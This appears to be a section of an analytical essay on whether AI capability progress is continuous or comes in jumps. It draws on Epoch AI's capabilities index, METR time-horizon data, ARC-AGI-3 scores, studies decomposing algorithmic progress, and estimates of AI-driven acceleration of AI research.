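The design of the network has changed little. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares the 2019 language model GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. DeepSeek-V3 divides work differently between parts of the network, among other changes, but the two do not look very different as algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling, but thinks that big laboratories have since begun to adopt larger changes to the network. Training has changed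 more, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that succeed. AI is therefore a little like the car after the petrol engine became standard, when other parts of the design were still changing.

There is no accepted theory of how capable an AI system could become, so nobody can tell how close the field is to a limit. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that AI can improve quickly without "a mature scientific theory" because developers can train systems directly on the measures they use to judge them. Practical and ethical constraints prevent this in medicine. Some components do have clear limits. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a training run can never use more than 100% of its chips' capacity, so optimising software for a given set of chips cannot produce exponential gains indefinitely.

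This mixture resembles semiconductors in the 1960s, when major new products were becoming rarer but chips were still improving very fast. It is also a problem for the maturity argument, because the best reason AI's present condition gives to expect small jumps is the rapid growth in effort, which is more typical of a young field than an old one. If spending levels off before AGI arrives, AI will look more mature, but the search model would then predict larger jumps, measured in years.

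### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts also looked for jumps in computer chess, using the Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The ratings from 1984 to 2018 showed no jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and the record was long enough to reveal one. This is stronger evidence than the similar finding for AlexNet, which relied on a much shorter record.

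*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) summarises an earlier review by Grace, which covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware had. Improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. She thought her estimates probably overstated the speed of progress, partly because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast.

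These records fit premise 1 reasonably well, but each covers a narrow task, and at least half of the gains in Grace's review came from hardware. Her review was also published in 2013, before AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky cites as a break in the trend for Go.

### The step to reasoning models

Language models do many different things, so a single test is a poor measure of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, except for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, whose score comes from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. (Epoch's figures vary slightly between editions.)

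| System with the best score | Date | Score | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.3 |
| First reasoning models | September 2024 | 136.6 | 29 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 15 |

The clearest candidate for a jump is the release of the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best score rose by 6.6 points in about 0.23 years, after rising by 3.3 points a year since GPT-4. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 2 years, so by AI Impacts' formula the models came about 1.8 years early (6.6 ÷ 3.3 − 0.23).

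This is far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, but hardly any system could have reached that threshold. A ten-year jump would have required a gain of about 33 points, five times the actual gain. The whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is about 40 points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying a model's training computation by ten adds about 15 points to its score, so developers would expect a 33-point gain to take about 160 times as much computation. At today's faster pace, a ten-year jump would require a gain of about 150 points.

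A trend this short and fast would look continuous by the historical standard even if a single discovery had produced most of it. The lack of a ten-year jump on this index is therefore almost no evidence for premise 1.

Another way to judge the step is by its share of total progress, which does not depend on the earlier rate. The September 2024 advance accounts for about 16% of the rise since GPT-4, and the September and December advances together account for about 31%, a large share for six months out of three and a half years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) likewise says that this kind of training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, was probably responsible for the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years.

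The leap may have come when it did because models had crossed a threshold. Reinforcement learning of this kind works badly, or not at all, on weak models, because a model cannot learn from its successes if it almost never succeeds. Millidge thinks it began to work partly because ordinary language models had become good enough to earn some reward at the start of training. Crossing this threshold put the record less than two years ahead of its trend, a smaller jump than the one made by the first non-stop transatlantic flight.

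### Faster progress since 2024

What followed looks more like a lasting change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year, so the 15 months after GPT-4 were slow even by the older standard. Measured against that earlier rate, the first reasoning models came only about seven months ahead of schedule. Using just the slow 15 months as the baseline makes both the change of rate and the jump look larger.

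Jumps and lasting changes in the rate of progress also tended to occur together in AI Impacts' historical cases. However, Epoch's index has no natural units, so the faster trend could partly reflect which tests Epoch has included and how it combines them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more natural unit, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Over the full series from 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, a 3.6-fold increase per year, but since 2024 it has doubled about every 89 days, a 17-fold increase per year.

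Both measures therefore show that AI progress has sped up, but they differ on how much. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, in which a system has to succeed 80% of the time. Doubling every four months is still much faster than the old rate, but it would multiply the horizon by about eight a year rather than 17.

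METR is also running out of difficult tasks. It says its current set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could only say that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least that length. METR could therefore miss a jump beyond 16 hours.

A ten-year jump would be as hard on this measure as on Epoch's. At one doubling every 196 days, ten years of progress multiplies the horizon by about 400,000. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, that would raise the horizon from tasks that take a person about five hours to tasks that take about a thousand working years. Much smaller jumps would still matter to anyone worried about AGI.

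### A sudden rise on ARC-AGI-3

The most dramatic recent rise in scores is on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system must work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI system was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

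This looks like a jump, but the formula cannot give a useful size for it, because the test had no earlier trend in March. If one takes March and July as the trend, the best score was rising by about 89 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra came only about three months early. But if somebody had run the test on older systems and found that the best score had risen from zero to 0.5% over the previous three years, the July result would be worth about 178 years of earlier progress. The size of the jump therefore depends on how long one imagines the test had existed.

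The scoring scale makes abrupt changes likely. A system that cannot work out what an environment requires may score close to zero no matter how much it improves in other ways. Once it can, it may succeed in many environments at once.

The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can remember and do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. That 37-point gap is larger than the gain from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI has found smaller effects on a programming test, where changing the harness altered scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

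ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other systems' scores. Some would argue that the higher figure is a better guide to what the model can do with good tools. Either way, part of a model's apparent jump may come from the software around it, which other developers can often improve quickly.

Epoch's broader index rose at about its usual pace when GPT-6 Astra appeared. This suggests that a particular skill improved abruptly while general ability improved quickly but steadily. But a new skill might barely move an average over many tests, even if it later turns out to matter a great deal, so the index doesn't rule out a more important change.

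### A few large ideas or many small ones

Smooth progress could come from many small ideas, or from a few large ones whose effects spread out over time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which was true of language models. Earlier researchers had estimated that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

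To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Their benefits also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older kind of network, would have given a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

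They then trained networks of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared modern transformers with LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that was common before transformers. For each design, they fitted a curve of the form:

Prediction error − 1.9 = a × (computation)^(−b)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could remove, because language is never completely predictable. The exponent b was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so ten times more computation removes about 19% of the avoidable error in a transformer and about 14% in an LSTM. A transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as a modern one's.

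The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. Across the error levels in the experiments, it rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. The table gives their breakdown of the total gain. The shares are calculated from the logarithm of the total because the gains multiply.

| Source of improvement | Gain by 2023 | Share of the total |
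|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Balancing network size and amount of data better | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes in the study | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, two changes account for 88% of the gains that their study could explain. They conclude that progress in algorithms has been less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes.

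The transformer did not cause a 352-fold jump when it appeared, because nobody was yet training at the scale of 2023. Developers gained the benefit gradually as they bought more computing power. A key innovation can therefore arrive without a jump, in a way that has no close parallel in the aeroplane or the bomb. This is another reason why smoothly rising scores need not come from small ideas.

The same mechanism could make a late idea more abrupt. Forethought points out that an algorithm worth a threefold gain today might be worth a hundredfold gain if researchers discovered it years later, when they had far more computation to use with it. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, a 352-fold gain in efficiency is worth about 38 points on Epoch's index, almost as much as the whole rise since GPT-4. So if researchers had somehow overlooked the transformer until 2023, its arrival might have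 been a very large jump. (This is rough arithmetic, since the conversion comes from models that already existed and not from a change of design.)

Forethought thinks that more computation makes very good ideas easier to notice, since even a badly built transformer would be obviously better than an LSTM at today's scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that an idea may look useless in small experiments and help only in large ones. Large experiments are rarer because they are expensive, so some of these ideas could still be undiscovered. They become more likely to be found as companies can afford more large experiments.

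### Objections to the two-idea account

The numbers behind this account are uncertain. Epoch AI objects that the experiments with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ calculations, whereas the conclusions concern models that used about 100,000 times as many. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, and a cruder check gave a range from 17-fold to about 2-million-fold. The same two changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. But few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

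The study also did no experiments on data, which may have contributed more to recent progress than network design. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

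The period Patel and Han studied begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their result does not conflict with a large earlier gain from the switch to transformers. They also warn that careful data selection helps small models most, and that improvements to the network may be valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible. Experiments with small models would miss most of that benefit.

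*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author claims no expertise in training language models, reaches a similar division by a different method. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, and by 2026 a programmer could train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. This 600-fold saving is measured, but its breakdown is the author's guess, with an eightfold gain from data, sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from software optimisation.

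The pattern seems to be one very large idea (the transformer, in 2017), much smaller changes to the network since then, and steady work on data. Reinforcement learning may be a second large idea, but nobody has measured its efficiency in the same way. Epoch AI adds that AI improved in the year before its article without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than the delayed benefits of the transformer.

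This supports premise 1 well within a single design, where the large gain came first and later ones were smaller, but it doesn't help much with premise 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* even takes the record as mild support for a sudden change. If researchers soon get most of the efficiency a new design allows, as they seem to have done with the transformer, a successor to language models might also become efficient soon after its discovery. The essay calls this weak evidence, and it comes from only one case.

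### AI systems that do AI research

Progress could also accelerate without any large idea if AI systems did more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues model this feedback loop and ask when it would become self-sustaining, so that progress kept accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model, this requires:

Return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

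Each term is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They set the return to research at about 1, because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on ability, measuring ability by the exponential of Epoch's index. The remaining term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

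Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers said in a company survey that AI made them about four times as productive, and the best Claude model in the comparison scored 16 points more than the one available when Anthropic launched its programming assistant in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit, and that the effect on research as a whole would be smaller still because research also needs experiments.

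They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger. An average over 16 points may hide much of that change. For instance, if the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, it would have been about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The return to research is also uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency now improves tenfold a year, but anything from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible. A higher figure would make the threshold easier to reach unless research effort had grown correspondingly faster.

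The laboratories' own measurements all point upwards:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.
- Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
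- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that went to running AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these directly measures how much faster AI is improving. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, a 100-fold increase may start from almost nothing, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Outside evidence suggests smaller gains. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025.

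Computing power may be the main constraint. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computation on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. More AI researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for the same chips. If the most important algorithms help only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, research without more computing power would be slower still. But AI researchers may be well suited to improving data, since they can train small models on different collections of text and compare the results.

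Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of research than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI reduced the first half to nothing, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down. If a spurt brought five times the normal rate of progress for six months, AI would be two years ahead of its trend, slightly further ahead than the first reasoning models were. This could happen without any single large improvement.

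In August 2025, METR published a small study in which experts and experienced forecasters estimated the chance that the combined growth of computing power and efficiency would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters. Much of the evidence from the laboratories is newer than those forecasts.

Even if AI research speeds up, AI may not improve faster at everything people do. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then advance very quickly in those fields but much more slowly at work that is harder to judge, and AGI would not arrive until AI could do that work too.
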